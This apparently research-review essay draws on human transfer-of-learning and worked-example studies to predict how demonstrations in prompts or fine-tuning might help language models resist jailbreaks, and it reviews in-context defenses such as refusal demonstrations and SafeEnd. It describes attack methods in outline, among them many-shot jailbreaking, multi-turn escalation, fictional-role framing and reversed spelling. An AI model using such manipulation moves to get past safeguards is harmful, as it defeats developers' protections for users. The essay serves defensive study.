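In their third experiment, Catrambone and Holyoak changed the wording of the puzzle to mention rays reaching the tumor "all at once", a feature shared with the stories. Between 10% and 23% of students solved it before a hint, still not reliably above the usual rate. Among students who compared the stories, however, 40% of those who mentioned some part of the shared solution then solved the puzzle, against 6% of the rest. Better problem solvers may have written better comparisons, so this doesn't prove that comparing the stories caused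 the success.

Many students had compared the wrong things, such as the presence of a hero who saves the day. The fourth experiment used more specific questions, including why it mattered that all the soldiers arrived together, and gave students model answers to study. Students then worked on a third problem, lighting a model ship in an aquarium using several dim lamps, and read its solution. After these lessons, 53% of students solved the reworded puzzle before a hint, but only 18% solved the original version. Among students who had received more general questions and no aquarium problem, about 10% succeeded with either wording.

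In the last experiment, everyone received three examples and the specific questions. The reworded puzzle came a week later, after an unrelated task, and 17 of the 23 people (74%) solved it before any hint. This result is impressive, but the test was very small, and a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 54% to 87%. The experiment also had no group that skipped the questions or the third example, so its result can only be compared with those of the earlier experiments. Catrambone and Holyoak say they cannot tell whether the questions, the extra example or the combination was responsible.

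A larger study found that comparing examples helped with a problem other than the laboratory puzzles. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, taught 124 management consultants about contingent contracts, agreements whose terms depend on a future event. All of them read the same two cases, but half compared the cases and the other half answered questions about each one separately. The consultants then negotiated in pairs over a different problem. In the comparison group, 59% of the pairs used a contingent contract, against 33% in the other group.

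Comparison might do this in two ways. It could leave a schema in memory that matches new cases better than either example does, because the schema has fewer irrelevant details. Or it could change how people interpret later cases, so that they see the structure from the start. When the consultants tried to recall a similar negotiation from their own careers, those who had compared the cases produced better examples, scoring 1.25 out of 2 on average, against 0.82 for those who had not. They had stored those memories long before the lesson, so a change in how they interpreted later cases can't be the whole explanation. The schema seems to have helped them retrieve the older memories.

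### Whether far transfer occurs

The psychologist Douglas Detterman took a much harsher view of this research in a 1993 book chapter, which Bransford and Schwartz quote. Detterman defined transfer as the degree to which people repeat a behavior in a new situation. He argued that most studies fail to find it, and that those claiming to find it use "the most generous of criteria". He agreed with Thorndike that transfer is rare and depends on how similar the two situations are.

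By this standard, much of the success with the tumor puzzle is not transfer. In the rise from 30% to 75%, the experimenter noticed the connection for the participants, and even the 74% result relied on three closely guided examples and a puzzle with helpful wording. *The Voice of Cold, Hard Truth to All Would-Be Educators* quotes Detterman's advice to teach people exactly what they need to learn, in a situation close to the one where they will use it. His one exception amounts to giving hints, since it promotes transfer by "explicitly pointing out where taught skills may be applied".

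Bransford and Schwartz accept that people seldom repeat a learned behavior in a new situation, but they object to the test, which they call sequestered problem solving. Like sequestered jurors, the people in these experiments have no books, colleagues or feedback, and they get only one try. Bransford and Schwartz would rather measure preparation for future learning, which is how well earlier lessons help people learn something new.

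In one of their examples, fifth graders and college students were asked to plan how to save bald eagles. Both groups produced hopeless plans, which by the usual test would mean that nothing from the college students' extra years of schooling had transferred. But when the researchers asked what they would want to find out, the fifth graders asked about individual birds, such as what they eat, while the college students asked about ecosystems and the causes of the decline.

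In a second, more rigorous experiment, some students looked for patterns in contrasting sets of data from memory experiments, and others summarized a textbook chapter about the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture and later predicted the results of a new experiment. The students who had worked with the data did much better. Other students worked with the data twice but never heard the lecture, and they did very poorly. A test right after the exercise would therefore have shown no benefit, even though the exercise was valuable.

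*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) extends the argument to cases in which people shouldn't repeat what they learned. When school principals tried the eagle problem, they also produced poor plans, some based on faulty analogies with other animals. But they were wary of their analogies and looked for more information. A test that rewards only repeating a learned response would miss that caution.

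The two sides disagree mainly about what an educator should want, and less about the results. For a jailbreak defense, Detterman's narrow test is closer to the real task, because the model has to respond to a message, often with no chance to learn from a mistake, and a wrong answer may already have done harm. Preparation for future learning matters more to the developer, who might find that a well-taught model needs fewer examples of a new attack. Some of the remaining disagreement arises because, as Barnett and Ceci complained, researchers had not defined transfer distance. The lightbulb and the fortress are both analogies to the tumor puzzle, but they produce very different rates of transfer.

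### Three predictions for language models

This research suggests three predictions about teaching a model to recognize manipulation. They are inferred from experiments on people rather than models, and some are better supported than others.

Prediction 1 is that protection falls as attacks get farther from the examples. Thorndike's account implies this because more distant attacks share fewer elements with the lesson. Structure-mapping implies it too, but a new surface should mainly make the lesson harder to notice, while a new structure should also make it harder to apply. The museum assistant might therefore fail against the pirate because it doesn't notice that the lesson is relevant, and fail against a series of yes-or-no questions because it can't apply the lesson even if it notices.

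Prediction 2 is that many failures of far transfer happen because the model doesn't notice that a lesson applies, so a cue at test time fixes them. The cue might be an instruction to check whether the new message uses any of the tactics in the examples. Holyoak and Koh's results suggest that a cue should work well when the attack differs from the examples in surface details, but less well when it differs in structure, because an example with a different structure is still hard to apply after the model notices it.

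A model doesn't have to recall a demonstration that is in its prompt, so if it fails to use the demonstration, it either didn't recognize that it was relevant or couldn't apply it. Attention weighs earlier tokens by how well they match the current one, and shared wording may contribute to that match as well as shared structure. If so, a demonstration about a wizard could have little influence on the answer to a message about tax forms, even when both hide the request in the same way.

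With fine-tuning, it is harder to separate a failure to notice that a lesson applies from other failures. The lesson is spread through the weights, and a model that never learned it may give the same harmful answer as one that learned it but did not apply it. A cue could distinguish the two, because if the model stops giving the harmful answer when cued, it had probably learned something useful from the examples.

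Such a test needs the same kind of control that Gick and Holyoak used when they gave the hint to people who had read an unrelated story. A warning about manipulation might make any model more cautious, so researchers would have to give the same warning to a model that hadn't seen the examples. They would also have to test harmless requests, in case the warning only made the model refuse more often.

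Models may be better than students at noticing that a solution they have learned applies to a new problem. A model has processed far more text than any student has read, including many descriptions of tricks and frauds, so it may be more like Novick's experts than her novices. Some of the failures in Catrambone and Holyoak's experiments probably occurred because participants believed that one psychology study had nothing to do with the next, and a model has no equivalent of that belief. However, the writer of a jailbreak may change its surface details to keep the model from connecting it with earlier attacks, whereas nobody wrote the tumor puzzle to hide its resemblance to a story about a fortress.

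Prediction 3 is that comparing examples teaches more than seeing the same examples separately. For a model, the comparison could be a short passage explaining that the wizard's role and the backward spelling both change the form of the solution without changing what the visitor receives. The experiments on people suggest that the passage should identify the relevant similarity. An open request to compare the examples might produce an irrelevant one, such as both visitors being polite, which would be the equivalent of the hero who saves the day.

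This is the least certain of the three. People read the stories one at a time and have to remember one while thinking about the other, but a model with both in its prompt can use them together without being told to compare them. Fine-tuning also tends to strengthen whatever helps across many examples, so it could pick out some of the common structure by itself. A fair test would give both conditions the same examples and explanations of equal length, so that the comparison was the only difference.

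## What makes a worked example teach more than itself

The students who read the fortress story had to work out its lesson for themselves. A math textbook usually gives more help by including worked examples. Research on worked examples began in 1985, when John Sweller and Graham Cooper published five experiments with algebra students. Some students studied solved problems, while others spent the same time solving problems themselves. In notes on the paper, Andy Matuschak reports that the students who had studied solutions then solved similar problems in about half the time, with a fifth as many errors, but seemed to have no advantage on problems that varied even modestly.

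On the five-step scale, the lesson worked at the first step but failed at about the second. If worked examples of manipulation transferred no further than that, they would protect a model against little more than the prompts it had already seen. Later researchers changed the design of the examples to see what would make the lesson transfer further.

### Why a solved problem helps a beginner

Suppose a student has to solve (a + b)/c = d for a. A beginner doesn't know which operation comes first, so the student tries one, compares the result with the goal, and keeps both in mind while choosing the next. Cognitive load theory, the usual explanation of the worked-example effect, says that people can hold only a few things in working memory, and this search uses working memory that the student needs for learning what kind of problem this is. A worked example removes the search by showing that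 one multiplies by c and then subtracts b.

Reducing the load doesn't guarantee that students learn more. *Effects of worked examples and algebra problem-solving skill on error* describes an experiment in which 63 students did homework with either worked examples or ordinary problems. During practice, the examples reduced errors only among students of moderate skill. On the test afterward, students who had studied examples reported less mental effort but did not make fewer errors.

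### The size of the effect, and what the tests measure

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 studies and found an average effect of 0.48. The effect was medium-sized whether students used the examples to learn a new skill or to practice one.

An effect of 0.48 means the average scores of the two groups differed by 0.48 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about 7 points. The University of Delaware, where Barbieri works, translates the effect into an average gain of 18 percentile points, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 68th percentile. If scores follow a bell curve, a random student who studied examples would outscore a random student who did not about 63% of the time. That is a useful gain for an easy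 change in teaching, but the two groups' scores still overlap a great deal.

Individual results varied widely around the average. An earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022), reported 185 effects ranging from −1.80 to 4.66, of which 41 were negative. It estimated that about 94% of the variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance.

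The average of 0.48 mostly describes near transfer. The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples* explains that in a typical experiment, students take a test on material they have just studied. Most of the studies that Barbieri and colleagues combined covered middle school algebra or geometry, and the outcomes included the percentage of correct answers and the number of errors. Arlene Vinion Dubiel, in Almy Education's *Using Worked Examples*, suspects that these tests measured whether students could carry out a procedure, not whether they could use it elsewhere. The meta-analysis compared types of examples and ways of using them, but it gave no separate averages for near and far tests, so it can't show whether later designs overcame the limit that Sweller and Cooper found.

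### Labels for the parts of a solution

One way to help learners apply a worked example to new problems is to show what each part of the solution is for. Catrambone (1994), in *Improving examples to improve transfer to novel problems*, calls these parts subgoals, groups of steps that serve one purpose. In one of his examples, scientists choose at random from 11 computers, and the task is to find the probability that the first three scientists get the three lowest serial numbers in order. The answer is 1/11 × 1/10 × 1/9, or 1/990.

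Every student saw a general equation for such problems. One group's solution then explained which numbers to insert, while the other group's gave the probability for each scientist on a separate, labeled line. The two solutions were about equally long.

The test began with a problem of the same kind. In another problem, 14 children hang their coats on 17 hooks, and students had to find the probability that the seven tallest get the seven hooks nearest the door, in any order. The answer starts with 7/17 × 6/16, so the top numbers are no longer 1. Two problems reversed the roles of people and objects. In one, a manager picks a secretary at random for each new chair, so the bottom numbers count people. The other, about players and bus seats, changed both the top and the bottom numbers. The table shows the share of students who got each part right. The first experiment had 66 students and the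 second had 78.

| Problem and part of the answer | Experiment 1: equation | Experiment 1: labeled parts | Experiment 2: equation | Experiment 2: labeled parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind, bottom numbers | 94% | 89% | 90% | 95% |
| Chairs, bottom numbers | 23% | 34% | 22% | 42% |
| Coat hooks, top numbers | 13% | 40% | 0% | 29% |
| Bus seats, top numbers | 10% | 43% | 0% | 32% |

The labels made no reliable difference on the problem most like the examples, so a test of near transfer alone would have missed their benefit. On the coat hooks and bus seats problems, they helped many more students see that the top numbers had to change. The labels helped much less when a problem's surface was misleading. The bottom numbers in the examples had always counted objects, and most students in both groups kept counting objects when they should have counted people. The labeled group's lead on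 the chairs problem was not statistically reliable in either experiment.

Catrambone's third experiment tested whether a label helps with only the part it names or with the whole problem. The 62 students studied algebra problems about two people sharing a job, in which each person's rate times their time gives the fraction of the job they do. The examples labeled the rates, the times or both. All three groups did almost perfectly on a problem like the examples. A second problem expressed one rate in an unfamiliar way, and 86% of students whose examples had labeled the rates got it right, against 55% of those who had seen only the times labeled. When a time was expressed in an unfamiliar way, between 81% and 90% of students who had seen labeled times got the problem right, against 57% of those who had not.

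The experiment had no group without labels, so it can't show how much labels help overall. But it shows fairly clearly that the benefit was limited to the labeled part.

Teaching the subgoals as rules, without examples, may not work. Catrambone notes that most attempts to teach solution procedures directly have failed and that learners prefer to work from examples. In LeFevre and Dixon's 1986 experiments, most people followed an example even when it contradicted the written instructions beside it.

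### Varied examples and wrong ones

Sweller and Cooper proposed showing students a wide range of worked examples. They expected critics to object that nobody could supply an example of every conceivable problem. Nobody can supply an example of every jailbreak either, so the practical question is whether a limited variety of examples helps with problems outside that range.

In 1994, Paas and van Merriënboer tested how worked examples and problem variety affect transfer in geometry. Students either studied worked examples or solved problems, and the problems were either similar or varied. According to Matuschak's notes on the study, variety improved transfer for students who studied worked examples but not for those who solved the problems themselves. Cognitive load theory's explanation is that variety takes extra mental effort, which students can manage only if the examples spare them the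 search for a solution. However, Likourezos and Kalyuga later found no support for the hypothesis they tested about variability, and they advise starting beginners on similar tasks with a lot of guidance.

Another argument for variety, unrelated to memory, is that it can separate rules that otherwise give the same answer. In Catrambone's examples, people always chose objects, so "count the objects" and "count whatever is being chosen from" gave the same result. Even a hundred more examples of scientists choosing computers would not have shown which rule was right. A single example in which secretaries were chosen for chairs would have been enough.

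Catrambone's first two experiments allow a rough check on whether an extra example helps, because students studied two examples in the first and three in the second, all of the same kind. Both groups scored lower in the second experiment on the top numbers for the coat hooks and bus seats. However, these were different students, and only those in the first experiment had to write out the method before the test, which may have helped them.

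Examples can also include mistakes. Barbieri and colleagues found larger effects in studies that used only correct solutions than in those that used incorrect ones, alone or mixed with correct ones. The 2022 version found no significant difference between these types of example, so this result may be fragile. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared incorrect examples with correct ones or with problem solving. The incorrect examples had a small advantage of 0.136. They helped more when students received an explanation of the error or had to explain it themselves.

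For a language model, the equivalent of an incorrect example is a manipulative prompt followed by a harmful answer and a note that the answer was a mistake. A manipulative prompt followed by a good response is a correct example, however dishonest the prompt. Incorrect examples carry a risk for models that they don't carry for students, because fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its target text. If that text included the harmful answer, the model would learn to produce it. To avoid this, the developer would have to put the harmful answer in the prompt and train the model only on the note.

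### When help gets in the way

Teachers can also remove help gradually, a method called fading. Students first study a complete solution, then solutions with more and more steps missing, and finally solve whole problems. The encyclopedia article *Expertise reversal effect* distinguishes fixed fading, which removes steps at points chosen in advance, from adaptive fading, which removes them as the student shows understanding. According to the article, fixed fading produces better results than ordinary problem solving, and adaptive fading also spares students explanations they no longer need.

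Unneeded explanations can hinder learning. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain post for teachers, cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues that covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. Students who knew little about a subject learned more with a lot of support than with a little, by 0.505 standard deviations. Students who already knew a lot learned less with more support, by 0.428 standard deviations. "Support" here covers many kinds of guidance besides worked examples. By this pattern, the weakest students in the algebra homework experiment should have gained the most from examples, but they made no fewer errors with them.

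### The dispute over self-explanation

A student can read every step of a solution without thinking about why it works. Teachers try to prevent this with self-explanation prompts, which ask students to explain the steps to themselves. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) includes a meta-analysis of 69 results on such prompts, first published by Bisra and colleagues in 2018. The average gain was 0.55. But Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples with these prompts helped less than worked examples without them.

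Bisra and colleagues combined studies in which some learners received prompts and others did not. Barbieri and colleagues instead compared the benefit of worked examples in studies that used prompts with the benefit in studies that did not. Those two groups of studies may also have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of the material, so this second result is weaker evidence that the prompts caused the loss.

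The tasks also differed. Bisra and colleagues included many studies of learning from text, for which Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists an average gain of 0.79. For worked examples, the average was 0.36, from only eight studies. The difference between types of task was not statistically significant overall, but it suggests that 0.55 may be too high for worked examples. Even 0.36 is a gain, though, so a conflict remains.

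Part of the gain may come from any explanation at all. Prompts produced an average gain of 0.67 over no additional explanation, but 0.35 over an explanation written by a teacher. Prompts also tend to take time. The gain was 0.41 in the few studies that gave both groups equal time and 0.72 in those that gave the prompted group more. Again, the difference was not significant.

Vinion Dubiel suggests that the negative result may also have arisen because the prompts in the worked-example studies were poor or because answering them overloaded the students. The wording does seem to matter. Clearing House Unterricht lists a gain of 0.87 for prompts that asked learners to develop a concept, 0.42 for prompts to justify something, and 0.19 for prompts about their own thinking. In Bisra's own experiment, 126 people read texts with general prompts, prompts about specific content, or no prompts. The people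 given general prompts did best on short-answer questions.

The evidence suggests that explaining can help, but that adding a request for an explanation to a good example does not reliably improve it. Prompts to self-explain produced an average gain of 0.53 on tests of transfer, about the same as on tests of recall. So there is no sign that the benefit is limited to near cases, though these averages come from different studies that define transfer differently.

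### Three predictions about the content of examples

Prediction 4 is that naming the moves in a manipulation helps with new combinations of known moves and much less with new moves. It comes mainly from Catrambone's third experiment, in which labels helped only with the parts they named. If the museum assistant's examples label the fictional role and the change of format as separate moves, the assistant should cope better with a wizard who spells the solution backward. The labels should help much less with a series of yes-or-no questions, which neither label describes. The prediction goes beyond the experiment, because Catrambone changed parts of a problem but did not recombine them.

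It could also be too pessimistic. An attack decomposition names the hidden request as well as the moves, and "find out what the visitor would end up with" is a subgoal that applies to any trick. Students who had learned to find each probability separately could sometimes do so in a problem that required new steps. Similarly, a model that had learned to look for the hidden request might still look for it when the move is new.

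Prediction 5 is that explained examples beat bare ones only if the explanation is right and the learner uses it in the answer. An explanation that blamed the wizard for the harm could be worse than a bare refusal, because it would steer the model toward the wrong rule, while the refusal would leave several rules open. The second condition reflects the finding that prompting people to explain something helps them more than giving them a teacher's explanation, which suggests that they gain something from producing the explanation themselves. For a model, a written analysis can directly affect the answer only if it comes first.

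Researchers dispute why self-explanation prompts failed, and the two proposed causes have different implications for language models. If the prompts failed because they overloaded students, we can infer little from the result about a model that can keep the whole example in its context. If they failed because the explanations were poor, a model trained on poor explanations should have the same trouble.

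Prediction 6 is that varied examples improve far transfer more than a larger number of examples of one kind. Experiments with people give it mixed support, and the explanation suggested by Paas and van Merriënboer's result depends on working memory. The argument about the two counting rules doesn't depend on working memory, and it applies equally to a training set in which every manipulative prompt has a fictional character. Adding a thousand similar prompts would not show whether the character is the problem.

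Working memory is also the main reason given for fading and for much of the harm that support does to experts, so neither finding supports a firm prediction about models. A capable model may already know the trick its examples explain. The explanation might then add nothing, whereas a human expert would have to spend effort reading it.

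## Demonstrations placed in the prompt

A demonstration in the prompt could either show the model which familiar task to perform or teach it a new task.

Suppose the developer shows the museum assistant a single request for a solution, followed by a polite refusal. Pretraining data contain many quizzes, surprise parties and other situations where someone keeps a secret, so that one example may be enough for the model to treat this conversation as another. It might then also deflect a series of yes-or-no questions, although the example included none. But if the museum also has a rule that hints may mention colors and never shapes, the model has to work that rule out from the examples. If they all involve the same two puzzles, it may settle on a rule that fits only those puzzles.

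In the first case, the demonstrations only remind the model to be careful, so the lesson applies wherever the model's existing skill does, and the details of the example hardly matter. In the second, the model has to learn from the examples themselves, so protection should fall as attacks become less similar to them (Prediction 1). An attack decomposition also helps more in the second case, because a model that only needs a reminder doesn't need an explanation of the trick.

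### A reminder of a known task

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues put the first idea into mathematical form in 2022, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, apply it to safety. On this account, the model behaves as if it assigned a probability to each task it might be facing and updated those probabilities by Bayes' rule. For k examples with prompts x and responses y:

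P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(y₁ | x₁, task) × … × P(yₖ | xₖ, task)

Suppose an attack has made the task "answer everything" nine times as likely as "refuse harmful requests". If a demonstrated refusal has a probability of 0.9 under "refuse harmful requests" and 0.1 under "answer everything", one such refusal multiplies the odds of "refuse harmful requests" by nine, which makes the two tasks equally likely. A second refusal makes "refuse harmful requests" nine times as likely as "answer everything".

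The formula has two testable consequences. An example with an ordinary question and an ordinary answer should change nothing, because its probability is the same under both tasks. The order of the examples shouldn't matter either, because the product is the same in any order.

Sewon Min and colleagues, cited by Wang, Yang and colleagues, found that for some tasks the format of the examples mattered more than whether their labels were correct. This gives the general idea some independent support, because the result would be odd if the model were learning the task from the labels.

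### Refusals as demonstrations

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), by Zeming Wei and colleagues, introduced in-context defense, in which the developer puts one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's message. The paper also introduced the corresponding attack, which uses harmful answers instead of refusals. The defense worked well against strings of characters that an attacker had optimized on another model. It was less consistent against prompts rewritten to hide their purpose, and weaker against attackers who adapted to it or supplied many harmful examples of their own.

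These examples contain only plain requests, with no manipulation. Every jailbreak is therefore at step four, a new move, because the examples include no moves for an attacker to vary or recombine.

Developers usually combine examples with written instructions, and Wang, Yang and colleagues tested how the two interact. Their role prompt described the model as a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, and their task prompt described its task as giving helpful, accurate and safe responses. Both included an instruction to refuse harmful requests. They added three examples to each prompt, either harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, or refusals of plainly harmful requests. They applied six well-known jailbreaks to the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test set and used a safety classifier to judge the answers. The table shows their safety rates converted into attack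 success rates.

| Model | No defense | Role prompt alone | Role + harmless | Role + refusals | Task prompt alone | Task + harmless | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 15.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 17.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.5% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 21.0% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 24.7% | 17.1% |
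| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 48.0% | 9.2% | 14.2% | 22.4% | 22.6% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

The instructions helped every model. Adding examples to the task prompt usually undid part of the benefit, and in two cases all of it. With three harmless exchanges after the task prompt, Llama-2 and Qwen-7B-Chat gave more harmful answers than with no defense.

Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The second claim is better supported. Their average gain for role prompts leaves out the model that reasons before answering, but their average loss for task prompts includes it. Over all five models, harmless examples lowered the role prompt's attack success rate by 0.1 percentage points, and examples of refusals raised it by 0.9. With the task prompt, harmless examples raised the rate by 6.6 points and refusals by 8.7. Across the study's four test sets,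 the average effect was slightly harmful for every combination of prompt and example type.

Wang, Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the damage comes from attention, though they did not measure it. The attention weights at each step add up to one, so three extra exchanges leave less for the task instruction. But they leave less for a role description too, which sits in the same place. Length also can't explain the results for Qwen3-8B, where harmless examples made the task prompt safer and refusals made it much less safe.

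The results don't fit the simple Bayesian account either. Under that account, harmless exchanges should have made no difference, yet with the role prompt they lowered the attack success rate of the four non-reasoning models by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 for refusals. With the task prompt, they raised it by 7 points. The examples' effect depended heavily on the text around them. All the models in the table are small and fairly old, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current ones.

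### One refusal after the request

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, put the example at the other end of the prompt to stop many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of unsafe answers. They first recorded two models' internal activity at the end of a fixed harmful request. When one harmful example preceded the request, the activity resembled that for other harmful requests. As the number of examples rose to 16, the activity moved steadily toward that for harmless requests.

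They interpret this as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. Under some simplifying assumptions, processing a set of examples shifts the activity in the same direction as a training step on those examples would. A refusal should then push it back:

total shift ≈ shift from the harmful examples + shift from the refusal

The SafeEnd defense appends one fixed exchange to the user's message, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal. The equation describes the exchange's effect on the model's activity at the user's request, which can't be literally right because the exchange comes after the request. In most chat models, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so the refusal can change only the activity from which the answer begins.

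Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd on four attacks. Two fill the prompt with harmful examples, and the other two, Crescendo and X-Teaming, work toward the harmful request over several turns. Across all four attacks and two sets of requests, SafeEnd reduced the average attack success rate from 76.7% to under 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 1.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro already resisted the two example-based attacks fairly well, but Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4o on every AdvBench request without SafeEnd and on none with it.

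The refusal worked far better at the end of the prompt than at the start or in the middle. Against many-shot jailbreaking on the HarmBench requests, the attack success rate on Llama was 63.5% without a defense, 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end. This effect of position is hard to reconcile with a formula in which order makes no difference. The older in-context defense, with ten refusals, still left Llama with an average attack success rate of 66.5% over the four attacks.

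The model rarely refused harmless requests, which suggests that it was not simply copying the most recent response. On two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, Llama's refusal rate rose by less than half a percentage point and Qwen's by at most 1.6 points. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. The effect of the refusal therefore seems to depend on what the model has already detected in the request, so the demonstration works more by reminding the model to refuse than by teaching it what to refuse. Chen and colleagues did not test a harmless exchange in the same position, so it is unclear whether the refusal was necessary or any interruption would do.

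There are reasons to wait for a replication. SafeEnd scored 0.0% in all sixteen tests against the two conversational attacks, which is unusual. The paper gives two different undefended rates for Qwen against 32 harmful examples, 39.5% and 22.0%. A single automated classifier did the main judging. Chen and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defense largely to future work.

All four attacks are again at step four, since the demonstration is a plain request with a plain refusal. The demonstration works against these distant attacks even though it contains no manipulation. This doesn't contradict Prediction 1, which concerns what a model learns from examples of manipulation. SafeEnd probably restores a refusal that the model learned in training and that the attack suppressed. It would presumably do much less against an attack whose harm the model doesn't detect.

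This also means that neither study can yield a transfer ratio, because no attack is near an example that contains no manipulation.

### The same lesson in the prompt and in the weights

A worked example of manipulation would be harder for the model to use than an example of a refusal, because the model would have to apply what the example describes. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared how well a model uses the same information when it is in the prompt and when it is in the fine-tuning data. They mostly used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they made up the facts so that the model couldn't have learned the answers in pretraining.

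One dataset described two groups of fictional celebrities. In the first group, the name always came before the description, while the second group appeared in both orders. The model then had to name celebrities in the first group from their descriptions. It was almost always right with the whole dataset in the prompt but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the dataset, because it tended to answer with names that had followed a description during training, regardless of the question. A model fine-tuned on explained manipulations could fail similarly, producing the phrase "fictional role" after a message about a wizard without being able to apply the idea to a message about a pirate.

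The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller on a richer dataset, which covered 110 categories of animals and objects under made-up names. Fine-tuning alone gave the model some ability to reverse facts, probably because related facts pointed to the same answer. Prompting still had a moderate advantage on reversed facts and simple deductions, but its advantage was minimal on the hardest test, which gave a single fact about a category and asked for everything that followed from it.

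To improve fine-tuning, Lampinen and colleagues then put the training documents in the model's prompt, had it write out what each one implied in light of the others, and added these inferences to the training data. On the celebrity test, fine-tuning on this larger set worked as well as putting the documents in the prompt, and on other tests it often worked better. A developer could do the same with worked examples of manipulation. The model would then be writing something close to the comparison passage in Prediction 3. Nobody in this study tried the method on jailbreaks.

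An exploratory experiment in the same paper comes closest to step three, a new combination of known moves. The researchers taught the model an invented operation on mathematical expressions, loosely based on differentiation. Each type of expression had its own rule, and training included some pairs of types but not others. To the researchers' surprise, the model did about as well on the missing pairs as on new examples of the familiar ones. This supports the hopeful half of Prediction 4, that a learner who knows the parts can handle them in new arrangements. When there were few examples, the model generally learned the operation better from the prompt than from fine-tuning.

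They also added a sentence to each training answer that named the two types of expression involved. With eight training examples, this improved the fine-tuned model only if the sentence came before the answer. This suggests that a model can use an analysis it has already written, as Prediction 5 requires. Sentences written by a language model gave no such benefit, and neither did consistent but arbitrary labels such as "Operation A". The experiment used only three training sets of each size, and the score measured how closely the output's text matched the correct answer.

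### Evidence that fine-tuning does as well

Other comparisons have favored fine-tuning. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, pointed out that earlier studies had given prompting an advantage by testing it on far larger models. They used the same OPT models and the same 16 examples for both methods. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the far test used sentence pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer. With examples from one dataset, fine-tuning beat prompting on the far test by 12 percentage points in a model with 6.7 billion weights and by 11 in one with 13 billion. In the largest model, with 30 billion, the two methods scored about the same.

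Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 open models meaningless strings of symbols generated by an invented grammar. They measured how well each model could tell correct strings from slightly altered ones, then changed one to five of the grammar's rules. On the original grammar, fine-tuning usually worked better than learning from the prompt. On the changed grammars, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on those closest to the original. Learning from the prompt also depended on which symbols the grammar used, and it worked worst with tokens that were rare in pretraining.

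These findings conflict less than they seem to. The celebrity test requires the model to reverse a sentence it has read, which it could do before the experiment began. The model has no such existing skill for the grammar test, so it has to learn the pattern from the strings, and neither method generalizes far. Model size also matters. Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat prompting on some tests in a smaller version of Gemini, and the OPT models were weak at using examples by today's standards.

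Recognizing manipulation is probably closer to the celebrity test, at least for a capable model, because the model could combine a good explanation in its prompt with what it already knows about tricks and frauds. If so, a worked example should transfer further when it is placed in the prompt than when it is trained into the weights, unless the fine-tuning data includes the inferences the model would have made from the prompt. But none of these three studies measured refusals or included other prompt text meant to override the lesson.

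### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared demonstrations that only refuse an attack with demonstrations that break the attack into its parts, when either is placed in a model's prompt. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It started with 80 jailbreak prompts, which one language model tried to improve while another built a defense. Whenever an attack worked, the defending model wrote a similar prompt that the target model would refuse, compared the two, and noted how to prevent the failure. Over up to ten rounds, it condensed these notes into one set of safety instructions.

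Jailbreaks succeeded on average 7.99% less often with the instructions than with the best rival defense, across ten types of attack and four models. The rivals included the 2023 in-context defense. Some test prompts came from the same collection as the original 80 and are probably at step two, while others came from separate attack methods and may be at steps three or four. Instructions written for one model worked nearly as well on the other three, where jailbreaks succeeded on average 2.86% more often.

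This result suggests that lessons from analyzed attacks can work better than plain refusals, but it doesn't show that the analysis made the difference. The final prompt contained general rules instead of worked examples, and those rules were developed over many rounds of attack and repair, while the refusals were not. The procedure also compared pairs of prompts, an approach consistent with Prediction 3, but the study had no version without the comparison.

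*Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes a system that avoids the problem of transfer by analyzing the incoming message and placing a structured safety report on it in the prompt. The model doesn't have to notice that an old example is relevant or match its parts to a new case. The system's success would therefore be weak evidence about worked examples, but its performance would be a useful upper limit in a test of them.

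Such a test could show the model the same few manipulative messages in every condition and vary only what follows each one:

| Condition | Text after the manipulative message |
|---|---|
| Bare | A one-sentence refusal |
| Padded | Unrelated harmless text as long as the decomposition, then the refusal |
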